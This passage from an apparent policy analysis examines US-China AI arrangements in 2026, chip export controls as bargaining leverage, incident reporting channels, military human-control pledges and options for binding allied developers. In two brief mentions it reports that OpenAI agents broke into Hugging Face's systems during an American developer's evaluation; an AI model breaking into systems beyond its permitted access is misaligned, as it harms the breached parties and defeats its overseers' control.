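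Mutual dependence limits what a chip group could do to China in the name of safety. If the group withheld supplies because a Chinese developer had ignored a safety rule, Beijing could restrict magnet exports, targeting the member least able to bear the loss. The same dependence discourages reckless moves, since each side knows the other can retaliate, but it also opens security rules to bargaining in trade talks.

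### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The September meeting produced the first joint arrangements on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The Chinese text includes both but calls the technology AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not mean that it covers systems that outperform people at everything. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military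 crisis communications, and that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

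Trump sounded different after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he told NBC, though he added that they "didn't get into the definition". Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview, he said more narrowly that no *major* military operation should begin without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not.

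China's own account of the meeting includes neither pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports only Xi's call for both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The longer Chinese version, Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
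|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Exchange views on risks and benefits; share testing methods | Exchange views on risks and benefits | How much detail about its tests each side will give |
| Incident channel | Alerts about serious "SI incidents" | Alerts about "AI incidents" | What counts, who answers and what happens next |
| Guardrails | "At least minimum guardrails" | Guard against safety risks | What the minimum is |
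| Military decisions | A human always involved | Not mentioned; AI to stay under human control | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

The gaps in the incident channel would be the easiest to close. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents qualify or what notice each side owes, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel. Governments solved the same problem for reactors in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, by adopting a convention that obliges a state to report any release of radioactive material that could affect another country's safety, and lists the facts it must supply. An AI equivalent would have to settle, for example, whether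 the United States should have told China about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The pledge on military decisions is harder to check, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the launch. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding covers many more weapons. However, Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

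### Beijing's reply to the San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the Commerce Department announced its new chip rule for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries at almost the same time. Beijing responded to the two measures quite differently.

On 16 November, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China would raise the declaration with Trump. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in communication. She also called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*). The next day her colleague Guo Jiakun accused the United States of economic coercion over the chip rule. He said it ran counter to "the common understandings between the two countries" and promised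 that China would do what was necessary to protect its interests (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*).

State media were blunter about the declaration after the summit. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and make the members' own companies lose customers.

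So Beijing made threats only over the measure with legal force. Despite both measures, Xi met Trump that week and called for closer coordination on AI safety.

### Do the controls give the group something to trade?

Supporters of using controls as leverage point out that China wants what the group withholds. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were asking Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. At Busan, Beijing then showed that it will give up one of its own controls to have an American one lifted. On this view, a group that controls lithography, memory and processors has more to offer than any one member, and could trade some access for inspections of large training runs or a limit on publishing the weights of dangerous models.

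No public account so far describes Washington offering to ease a chip control in return for a safety commitment. Bessent told CNBC that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". The United States tightened its controls days before Shenzhen, and the guardrails that followed were undefined, so the pressure didn't prevent an understanding but didn't achieve much either.

Access to chips is also losing value as an incentive for China. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy, as the country builds up its own industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind, which would leave the group's hold on lithography and memory intact. But offering to lift those controls gives the group leverage only if governments are prepared to do it, and they are the controls Washington would least like to lift, since that would speed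 up the rival it is trying to delay.

Another difficulty is that a lagging state may see a safety limit as a way to keep it behind, as China seems to have done with nuclear arms. It denounced the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests as an attempt by the existing powers to keep their monopoly, and exploded its first bomb the following year. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992 and stopped testing in 1996, when it already had a working arsenal. China might accept limits on frontier AI more readily once it had caught up, but the controls are meant to keep it from catching up.

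### Do they drive China away?

Critics think the group's export controls are weakening its influence over China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers are adapting to their hardware limits instead of stopping, citing DeepSeek and Huawei's 2023 smartphone. As China builds its own supply chain, the group has fewer exports to which it can attach safety conditions.

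Chatham House does accept that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies, and it wants to keep them alongside compute thresholds and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. This supports improving the group rather than abandoning it. China already wanted its own chips before the controls. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. But the controls gave Chinese chipmakers, which had preferred foreign machines while they could get them, a reason to help local suppliers improve.

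The claim that controls make China distrust safety talks is harder to test. In July 2024 Beijing suspended consultations with Washington on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. By that precedent, China might have cancelled the AI dialogue over the November chip rule, but it did not. Perhaps it wanted the tariff truce, which runs out in January 2027, or has its own reasons to worry about AI accidents.

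Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, gave a simpler reason for the thin results in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026). She said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as central to their rivalry, and "that makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". If she is right, dropping the chip controls would not by itself bring much deeper cooperation.

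### Could the group bind its own developers?

Members could use the group to hold their own companies to common rules, which would not require China's agreement. The Hugging Face breach began in an American developer's evaluation, and a testing and security standard for American, European and Asian developers would apply to most of the companies able to cause a similar breach.

The usual objection to a group without China is that Chinese developers would not stop for it. ABC News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised a similar concern when he announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's development that month. The two competitors held back without any agreement with China, though each can resume whenever it likes.

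The larger a group's lead, the longer it could pause without losing it. By the rough calculation used earlier, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power is about a year behind, so a six-month pause by every developer in the group would use up half the lead. If controls had frozen the rival's hardware, the lead would be about two years and the same pause would use up a quarter of it. The case for binding the members is strongest for measures that delay them by only weeks, such as testing before release, protecting model weights and reporting incidents promptly, and weakest for a long halt.

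The United States would have to accept much that it has so far refused. The conditions would have to apply to chips sold at home. Partner governments would need to see test results, and a bad result found in London or Tokyo would have to be grounds for delaying an American release. The United States would also have to keep to the rules in years when no Chinese company followed them.

On the day he met Xi, Trump ruled out something much milder, saying "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and that he would not allow them. Yet his administration had taken two Anthropic models off the market in June with a single letter, so it is willing to stop a developer when it makes the judgement itself. Under a common rule, it would have to share that judgement with governments it is used to instructing.

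**Could partners insist?** Taiwan could hold back finished processors and South Korea much of the memory, but the reasons that kept the Netherlands from using ASML this way apply more strongly to them, because both depend on the United States for their defence. Acting together would spread the harm from American retaliation, but would not replace American troops or weapons. Chatham House adds that American and Chinese companies own most of the world's AI infrastructure, so controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing will maintain them.

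Partners have had more success by asking for something in return for what Washington wanted. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and other states feared that inspections under the proposed Non-Proliferation Treaty would burden their nuclear industries and spare American ones. To win these states' signatures, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors, although the treaty did not require this of the United States.

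The equivalent today would be for the Netherlands and Japan to match American equipment controls in exchange for joint testing of American models. They would need to ask soon, because Washington will have less reason to make concessions for their agreement if the MATCH Act lets it control their exports directly. They would also have to want safety rules more than relief for ASML and Tokyo Electron, but the Dutch government has asked for relief in the current negotiations with Congress.

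The EU's AI Act already gives European governments a way to put pressure on AI developers without using a chokepoint. It requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to assess risks and report incidents, among other duties, and sets fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A developer can avoid these duties by not releasing a model in the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. The duties also apply mainly to models on the European market, so they do little about a model that an American developer uses only internally.
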